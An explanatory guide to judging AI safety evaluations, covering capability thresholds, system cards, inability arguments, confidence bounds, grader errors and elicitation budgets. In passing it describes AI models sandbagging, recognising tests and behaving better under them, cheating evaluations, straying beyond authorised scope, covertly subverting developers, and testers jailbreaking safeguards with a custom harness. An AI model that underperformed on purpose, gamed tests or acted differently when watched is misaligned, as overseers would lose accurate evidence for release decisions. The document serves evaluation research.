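# How to judge whether AI safety evaluation results can be trusted

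## What safety evaluations are and how their results reach a release decision

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or tends to behave in ways that would. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run many of these tests before a release and publish a good part of the results. They use the results to decide whether to release a model, who may use it, and what protections to put around it. Government institutes and independent research groups also test some of these models.

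### Kinds of test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A common format in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag task. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and give the model software tools for getting in. The model either recovers the flag or doesn't, so a program can score the attempt. Government testers in Britain rely heavily on this format, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers tell the model to break in and help it do so, so the result doesn't show whether it would try unprompted.

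An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people or sabotages their work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reports results from an evaluation OpenAI built around difficult or impossible tasks, to see whether a frustrated model strays outside its authorised scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Lack of skill can hardly explain GPT-6 Astra's result, since the model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking ability.

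A safeguard test checks the protections around a model, such as its training to refuse certain requests and its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. The tester plays the attacker, and a typical task is to find a jailbreak, a wording or trick that gets a protected model to help with something like an attack on critical infrastructure.

Automated tests take little effort and cover many topics. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful output from the model, covering fewer topics in more depth. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute has described a tiered scheme that starts with a few days of automated tests. A worrying result triggers one to two weeks of manual work, and further concern triggers several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an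 uplift trial. This saves a lot of effort, but if the automated tests miss a problem, evaluators may never run the more thorough ones.

### One result, from test run to release

A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a new model, containing test results and the reasoning behind the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is a convenient example because one score was almost exactly at the threshold.

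Developers first define the levels of ability that would call for action. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. A model reaches the threshold called CB-1 (for chemical and biological) when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons of a known kind and use them with potentially catastrophic results. OpenAI has two similar levels, High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups tests by the level they inform.

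Nobody can safely test for CB-1 directly, so Anthropic uses proxy tests. It developed two long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, in which the model must design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. Models with their safety training intact tend to refuse such tasks, which would lower their scores even if they were capable of the work. Several of the scores on Anthropic's CB-1 tests therefore come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version of the model without that training.

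The scores on the two tasks were 0.81 and 0.87. Both are above the mark, the first only barely. Two other tests bear on the same threshold, and their results conflict. On a multiple-choice virology exam with images, the model scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the expert average of 0.221. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, the model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires all ten. Anthropic doubts that this last test is very informative about working viruses and plans to retire it. No formula combines the four results into a decision. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and applied the protections that go with crossing it.

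The score of 0.81 probably made little difference. Anthropic was already treating earlier and generally weaker models as CB-1, so it would almost certainly have treated this one the same way at 0.79.

CB-2 was harder to judge. A model reaches this threshold when it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not reach it. Biology experts who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors, dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and few new ideas.

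One exercise, however, gives some evidence against the idea that scarce expertise remains a firm barrier. Five teams, each combining biology training with skill in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. But five teams is a tiny sample, and crop defence is not weapon design.

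In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the successor model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model also falls short of CB-2, but he wanted to know what higher number would have met the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders can check little more than whether the judgement seems sensible.

Anthropic then released the September model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser protections, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. The company kept this arrangement in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). So crossing a threshold need not stop a release, but it can change the terms. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed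 deployment if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it was above one and the company had put the required safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. OpenAI's practice looks similar from outside. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI still released it to paying customers.

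Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1, and the company wrote the card and made the release decision, with some input from outside testers. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2024 rules, describes the final formal step, in which staff send the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer a report on the model's capabilities, with a recommendation.

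Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report that covers all its models. The most recent is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, and later system cards explain how each new model changes that assessment. A judgement about one model can therefore depend on a judgement about an earlier one. Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same classification, CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives as one reason that its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. If the judgement about Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the one about Opus 5.5 may well be wrong for the same reason.

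### Who else does the testing

METR is a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own and how much they speed up AI research. It tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, and its findings were consistent with the company's low rating of the risk from automated research.

Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Until recently, outside groups mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, and Apollo has begun moving its work inside developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reported that on 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo.

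The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for the British government before and after release. The institute and Apollo both contributed alignment tests to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In its early guidance, the institute said the science was too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department created from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. Its job was to test models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. People still disagree about how independent any outside tester can be, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also found open questions about the science.

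### The inability argument

The simplest reason to think a model safe is that it can't do the harmful thing. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument and break it into steps, roughly as follows:

1. A red team has worked out how users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
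3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on them.
4. That extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the people (or models) it stands in for.

The low score is only step 3, and the other steps need separate support. Step 6 is especially hard to justify because no red team thinks of everything. But if all six steps hold, the model would be harmless even on an unmonitored server, so the developer needs neither classifiers nor confidence in the model's good intentions. This is why a low score can weigh heavily in a release decision.

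A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model may fail a task only because the testers didn't find the right approach. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. They conclude that current evaluations cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. For misuse by people, they accept a lower standard in principle, because testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. That is still difficult when the attacker is a hostile state.

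If a developer can't show that a model is unable to cause harm, it needs another argument for safety. Clymer and colleagues describe three: control (the safeguards would stop the harm), trustworthiness (the model could cause harm but reliably won't) and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for the system). Safeguard tests provide evidence for control, and alignment evaluations provide evidence for trustworthiness. The Mythos 5.1 decision combines inability and control arguments. Anthropic relied largely on inability for novel weapons, but could no longer do so for known weapons, so its claim of low risk there rests on control.

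A developer can set out such reasoning in full as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. A safety case needs a stated objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer holds. The objective in the paper's sketch is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Anthropic's August risk report has much the same structure. Its section on misalignment makes a series of numbered claims, the first of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong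 covert capabilities.

### False reassurance and false alarm

An evaluation error can make a model look safer than it is (false reassurance) or more dangerous (a false alarm).

Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that solves more than 80 tasks out of 100. Model A could solve 85, but the testers give it a poor harness (the prompts, tools, memory and retry logic around a model during a test) and it solves only 70, so the company releases it without the safeguards it needed. Model B can solve only 74, but its training data included the answers to 9 of the other 26 tasks. It repeats those answers and scores 83, so the company adds safeguards it didn't need. Unneeded safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, but the mistake with Model A could lead to deaths if the tasks concerned biological weapons.

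The same flaw can have different effects in different kinds of test. The table gives the usual direction.

| Problem | Dangerous-capability test | Alignment test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation: testers fail to draw out the model's best performance | Score too low: false reassurance | Model may lack the means to misbehave: false reassurance | Attacks too weak: false reassurance |
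| Sandbagging: the model underperforms on purpose | Score too low: false reassurance | Skill at deception stays hidden: false reassurance | Successful jailbreaks look harmless: false reassurance |
| Contamination: tasks or answers were in the training data, or the model can look them up | Score too high: false alarm | Model may know the expected behaviour: false reassurance | Safeguards may fit only the known attacks: false reassurance |
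| Cheating: the model gets credit through a flaw or a forbidden method | Score too high: false alarm | Good marks without good behaviour: false reassurance | Either error, depending on the flaw |
| Evaluation awareness: the model recognises the test | Model may hold back: false reassurance | Behaviour looks better than it is: false reassurance | Model may refuse more than in real use: false reassurance |

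A capability score can contain errors in both directions at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Leaked answers can raise a score while a poor harness lowers it, both by unknown amounts.

The capability column also applies only to abilities that nobody wants the model to have. Some safety claims depend on a model being good at something, as when a developer uses one model to watch another for misbehaviour. Leaked answers would then make the monitor look more capable than it is and give the developer false reassurance.

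## Stating the claim and working out what the numbers can support

Suppose a developer announces that its new model has no dangerous hacking ability. That could describe a model that solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks or one that solves 70%, because the developer never said how much ability would be dangerous. A developer can avoid this problem by writing the claim before the test, in enough detail that some possible result would show it to be wrong.

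### A claim that a result could refute

A checkable claim names the system, the behaviour, the test conditions, the threshold, and the score that would change the decision. For an invented model it might look like this:

- System: Model M, the 1 March snapshot, without refusal training, in a harness with a command line, a browser and memory that carries over between steps.
- Behaviour: breaking into a simulated company network and copying a marked file, with no human help.
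- Conditions: 59 different networks, one attempt at each, with at most eight hours and $200 of computing per attempt.
- Threshold: on networks of this kind, the model succeeds less than 5% of the time.
- Decision: if the model never succeeds, the company releases it without extra cyber safeguards. If it succeeds even once, the company adds them.

The threshold applies to the model's true success rate, which nobody can observe, so the decision rule has to use the score instead. A score from 59 attempts gives evidence about the true rate. If that rate were exactly 5%, the model would fail all 59 attempts just under 5% of the time, so seeing no successes would be surprising.

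That protection no longer holds if the team can change the rules after seeing the results. Suppose the model succeeds on one network, and the team decides that network was unrealistic and starts again with 59 new ones. A team that allows up to four sets of 59 has about an 18% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is 5%.

The rule can also trigger safeguards that a model doesn't need. A model with a true success rate of 1%, well under the threshold, has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts. The team could instead run 93 attempts and allow one success. This gives the same protection against a model with a 5% rate and cuts the chance of a false alarm for a 1% model to about 24%.

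A precise threshold can still be the wrong one. Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 gave an exact threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The model would reach it by passing at least half of a set of tasks, where one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. Anyone with the results could have checked whether the model reached the threshold, but *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the policy think tank IAPS, objected that the threshold is hard to translate into risk to society.

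In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss the more direct alternative of limiting the risk itself. For example, a developer might promise that its model will not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. A risk limit is more principled than a capability threshold, but much harder to evaluate. They suggest using risk estimates to choose the capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds day to day. A reader can then trace each threshold back to a stated amount of harm.

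### Capability, comparison and safeguard claims

The right test conditions depend on the kind of claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) divides claims into three kinds.

A capability claim is about what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance, so they should use the strongest harness and the largest budget that a capable user could reasonably have. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tried, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

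A comparison claim is that one system outperforms another under equivalent conditions, so the tasks, scoring and budget must be the same for both. METR's time-horizon estimates, which measure the length of task a model can complete in terms of human working time, are used to make such comparisons. When METR expanded its task set and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and tested models again under the new setup. Otherwise, a jump in the estimates might have come from the software rather than the models.

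A safeguard claim is that the protections hold up against a particular kind of attacker. When the UK AI Security Institute's expert red team tested GPT-5.5, it built a custom harness that inserted a jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there across turns. The team got prohibited answers across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. If it had tried only simple prompts, the results could have supported only a claim about resistance to simple prompts. An attack with an unrealistically large budget, however, makes the danger look greater than it is.

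A comparison can rank two models correctly without showing how well either could perform, but people easily treat it as a claim about capability. For example, if two models score 40 and 45 in a shared harness that suits neither, the ranking may be right, but one or both might reach 60 in a more suitable harness.

OpenAI leaves alignment claims out of the scheme and says they need more work. The same five-part format can still help, but the conditions become the hardest part to write. GPT-6 Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test of frustrating tasks supports a claim about similar tasks, but it takes a separate argument to show that those tasks resemble the situations in which the model will be used.

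OpenAI also lists what a report should contain: the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The list is good, but it omits the score that would have changed the decision. Without that score, a reader can know exactly how testers got a result but not whether it was reassuring.

### From a failed test to a missing ability

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions a developer needs in order to infer from low scores that an existing model is safe: the evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm, the proxy tasks are valid, and the elicitation was adequate.

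A proxy is valid here if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task, so a model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous task. Success at the proxy need not be sufficient, so a model that passes may still lack some other skill the dangerous task requires, and a high score on one proxy doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

A team might want to show that a model can't break into company networks. As a proxy, it tests whether the model can find and exploit flaws in software, and the model fails every task. But attackers also get in with stolen passwords or by tricking employees into revealing them, and a model that is bad at exploiting software might be very good at writing deceptive emails. Being able to pass the proxy tasks is therefore not necessary for breaking in, and the result supports only the narrower claim that the model can't get in through software flaws.

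The team could add tasks for the other routes, or test whole intrusions on simulated networks. It could also check whether any existing model fails the software tasks but completes a whole intrusion, which would show that the assumption is false.

The DNA-screening test in the Mythos 5.1 card raises the same problem. The model did poorly at designing DNA that evades screening. If every route to a weapon required that skill, this result would be strong evidence that the model couldn't help build one, whatever it scored on other tests, but Anthropic didn't treat it that way.

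Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify proxy validity for misuse by people, provided the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would take.

The claim that elicitation was adequate is also easier to defend for misuse, because evaluators can have advantages that the public lacks, such as a model without safety training and the ability to train it further. As Barnett and Thiergart point out in their other 2024 paper, someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) gets those advantages too. Anyone whose claim relies on these advantages should therefore state that it also depends on the company's security.

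They propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions, that outside experts review the justifications, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. They also say that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so many people will find the last requirement too strong. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without that requirement, because a reviewer could then challenge a particular assumption instead of the conclusion in general.

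### Whether published reports meet this standard

In 2025, critics argued that the big developers' evaluation reports mostly did not support their safety claims. The critics mainly objected that the developers published scores, often high ones, without explaining why those scores indicated safety.

OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported, and OpenAI noted that the fourth was nearing its ceiling. The company didn't explain what result would have led it to conclude that the model had this ability. Anthropic ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in Claude Opus 4, but for one key set of three simulated networks, it reported only that the model generally did better than its predecessor, which had already beaten two of them.

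Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an "early warning" alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Setting an alert level below the real threshold is a good idea because it gives a developer time to prepare. But critics complained that Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, did not publish the levels or say what would change its mind.

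None of this showed that the models were dangerous. It showed that outsiders couldn't tell from the reports.

The closest thing to a reply from Anthropic is in its scaling policy, which argues that the company can't yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic dropped predefined evaluations in 2024, it explained that such tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change often. This is a fair reason not to fix a test two years ahead, but a poor reason to run one without first setting the passing score.

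Reports in 2026 are better in some respects. The Mythos 5.1 card gives a threshold for a notable score on its long virology tasks, but not for CB-2. In its playbook, OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to state their claim and show that the result is valid, which is much of what the critics wanted.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size and question wording. In a post on the review, METR (2026) added that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

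Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* that by August Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability. Once models score near the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish a model just over a threshold from one far beyond it, however carefully the team words the claim.

### Revised thresholds

Developers also change the thresholds themselves. Section 1.3 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists two such changes since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

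Anthropic revised the research threshold in April and again on 8 July. Under the July wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

The July change addressed whether AI meets the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that without AI tools, progress this year would have fallen to half its usual rate, and that the tools brought it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the overall rate is the same as last year. Anthropic decided that this doesn't meet the threshold, because it wants the threshold to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and in this case the trend might just continue. The company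 also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The argument is reasonable, but someone worried about how heavily a company relies on AI for its own research would want to count that case. The timing also invites suspicion. The August report covered events up to 15 July, a week after the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by then, but agreed that the risk was low.

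Anthropic says it revised its wording on novel weapons in May to better track the threat it is concerned about. The current version fixes several details that a developer could otherwise argue about later. It specifies a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without that fixed date, each new model would be compared with a world its predecessors had already made more dangerous. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that replacing scarce experts is the main scenario but worries that the wording now covers only that route.

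He also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He wants developers to keep to the original wording even then, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons why a result shouldn't count. But he accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise it would never dare to write a strict one.

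In an older example, from October 2024, Anthropic changed its autonomous-replication threshold, for which the Claude 3 card had given an exact boundary, into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The company had concluded that abilities at the level it first chose didn't need the stronger safeguards. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the new policy predefined almost nothing and left the judgement to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release.

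When a developer changes the wording of a claim, outside readers may be unable to tell an honest correction from a convenient one. The developer can help by reporting each result under both the old and the new wording. Anthropic (2026) already publishes its earlier policies with the changes marked, so readers can attempt this comparison themselves. If the verdict is the same under both wordings, the revision made no difference to that release. If the verdict differs, the developer needs to justify the new wording with an argument that would have been just as good before the score was known.

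### What a run of failures can rule out

Even with a good claim and a valid proxy, a score from a limited number of attempts is only an estimate. Suppose a model fails all 30 of its attempts. If its true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

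If a model fails all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, which is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. With 300 failures in 300 attempts, the bound falls to about 1%. When every attempt fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. A single success in 30 attempts puts the bound at about 15%.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above 9.5%, fewer than one run in twenty would come out clean. The 95% is not the probability that this model's rate is below 9.5%, which also depends on what people knew about the model beforehand.

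The calculation accounts only for chance. If a poor harness keeps the model from succeeding, 300 attempts will give a tighter bound on its success rate with that harness, but the model could still succeed more often with a better one.

### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

Attempts in an evaluation are often not independent. Thirty attempts may be five tasks tried six times each, and a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Statisticians measure this with the within-task correlation, which is 0 when two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 when the model either always solves a given task or never does.

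For m attempts per task and a correlation of r, a standard approximation is:

effective sample size = total attempts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With six attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3.5. The 30 attempts provide about as much information as 8.6 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to about 29%. The table shows how the design affects the bound when every attempt fails and the correlation is 0.5.

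| Design | Total attempts | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 1 attempt each | 30 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 5 tasks, 6 attempts each | 30 | 8.6 | 29% |
| 5 tasks, 60 attempts each | 300 | 9.8 | 26% |
| 50 tasks, 6 attempts each | 300 | 86 | 3.4% |
| 300 tasks, 1 attempt each | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

Running ten times as many attempts at the same five tasks adds almost nothing. New tasks help a great deal, but they take more work to write, so evaluators will often be tempted to run more attempts instead. A run of pure failures contains no information about the correlation, so the team has to take it from earlier models or try several values.

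Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for scores in the middle of the range. A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another. The clustered version accounts for related tasks, such as several questions about one passage, which the usual formula treats as independent. Miller found that clustered standard errors on some popular tests were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

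Suppose a model solves 70 out of 100 tasks and the threshold is 80. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is 4.6 points and the 95% upper bound is about 78, so the model seems to be under the threshold. If the tasks are instead 20 groups of five close variants, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the standard error is 7.9 points and the upper bound is about 83, so the team can no longer rule out that the model is above the threshold. Clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping, are unreliable when there are few groups. They are also zero when every attempt fails, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty, so the team should use the upper bound instead.

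When two models attempt the same tasks, the team can compare them with a smaller margin of error by analysing the differences task by task, as Miller also recommends. Suppose one model solves 70 out of 100 tasks, another solves 80, and their results differ on only 14. If the team treats the results as separate samples, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points. Pairing the results by task reduces the margin to about 7 points, so the second model is clearly ahead.

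The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, addresses this problem in its 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated attempts can measure accuracy on the benchmark very precisely and still leave accuracy on the wider population uncertain, as with the five tasks in the table. Safety claims nearly always concern the wider population, because attackers won't limit themselves to the test questions. NIST describes statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability, which helps to separate the two sources of uncertainty.

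### Rare successes

A low success rate per attempt may offer little protection if an attacker can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A test with 30 attempts would probably miss this risk, because all 30 would fail about 74% of the time.

The counting method can greatly change a published score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

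Whether retries help an attacker depends on the task. If the model has a 1% chance of breaking into any network on each attempt, an attacker who keeps trying will probably get in eventually. But if it always breaks into one network in a hundred and never into the others, retrying on one of the others achieves nothing. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. That is usually easy in hacking but much harder with a plan for growing a virus, which he may be unable to check without a laboratory. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure it. At a 1% success rate and $5 per attempt, that is $500, which almost anyone could afford.

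Suppose a developer wants to claim that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.05%, and showing this by sampling alone would take more than 5,800 independent attempts without a success. Few teams can run that many attempts on long tasks, so most will need other evidence, such as how far the model gets before it fails. A model that never completes the first of ten steps is more reassuring than one that regularly completes nine.

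### Mistakes by graders

The arithmetic so far assumes that every attempt was scored correctly. A program can check for a captured flag with little risk of error, but evaluators often use another AI model to grade written plans or long conversations, and that model can miss successes or count failures as successes.

Suppose a grader catches 80% of real successes and wrongly credits 2% of failures. A model with a true success rate of 1% makes 300 attempts. On average, the grader will flag about eight attempts as successes, of which only two or three are real, and the apparent success rate will be 2.8%. A person can fix this with little effort by reading the eight flagged attempts.

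Missed successes are harder to find because they are hidden among hundreds of attempts marked as failures. Say the grader marks all 300 attempts as failures, and a person rereads 100 of them at random and finds no mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as seven of the 300 (2.3%) could still be successes, so the team can't claim the 1% upper bound on the success rate that 300 confirmed failures would support. The team could reread all the attempts, or first test the grader on a large set of known successes to measure how many it misses.

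## Checking that the model was tested at its full ability

A correctly graded score with a small margin of error still describes only what a model did in one setup. The same model might have solved more of the tasks with a better prompt, a longer run or extra training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do in the best possible setup. Nobody can measure this gap exactly, because nobody knows the best setup. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, unless cheating or leaked answers have inflated it.

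Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt the tester used. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get that performance. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words like a professional, but it can't include a French-English dictionary, because that would supply the ability being tested. Testers may not find a reasonable prompt that works even if one exists, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

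Testers can narrow the gap between a model's test performance and its full ability with methods that range from nearly free to costing millions of dollars. Attackers can use most of the same methods, so how much effort testers should make depends on which attackers the safety claim is about.

### Prompts, tools and harness

Anyone with an account can rewrite a prompt in a few hours, but the effect is hard to predict. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, an effect few testers would think to check for.

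Improving the tools and harness takes days or weeks of engineering. A harness feature called compaction matters a lot on long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long hacking attempt produces more than that. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary so the model can carry on without losing track. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges (simulated networks) when the harness used compaction, so testers without it would have underestimated the model.

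OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible minimum because any customer can use Codex, and a claim about what customers can do with a model is hard to defend if the testers used a worse harness than customers have. Tests with a custom harness estimate what a more skilled attacker could do, one who can program and is willing to spend weeks building a harness.

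### Token budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model may use per attempt. OpenAI reports that in cyber-range tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raising this limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still increasing at the highest limit tested. AISI expects further gains beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

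AISI researchers later looked at five models on one of these ranges, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing a large share of the steps. No model AISI tested finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have suggested that none of them could finish it.

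Large budgets also help on shorter tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tests. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and none cost as much as $60. Almost any attacker could afford that, but the expense is a bigger problem for testers, who need many tasks and several attempts at each.

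The token budget can greatly affect headline results. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models were estimated to complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours 80% of the time when given 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the estimated task length at the same success rate rose to 14 hours. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

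Bigger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models through five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same simple harness for all of them. The table shows the models' average gain when the budget rose above the level typical of published evaluations.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
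| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

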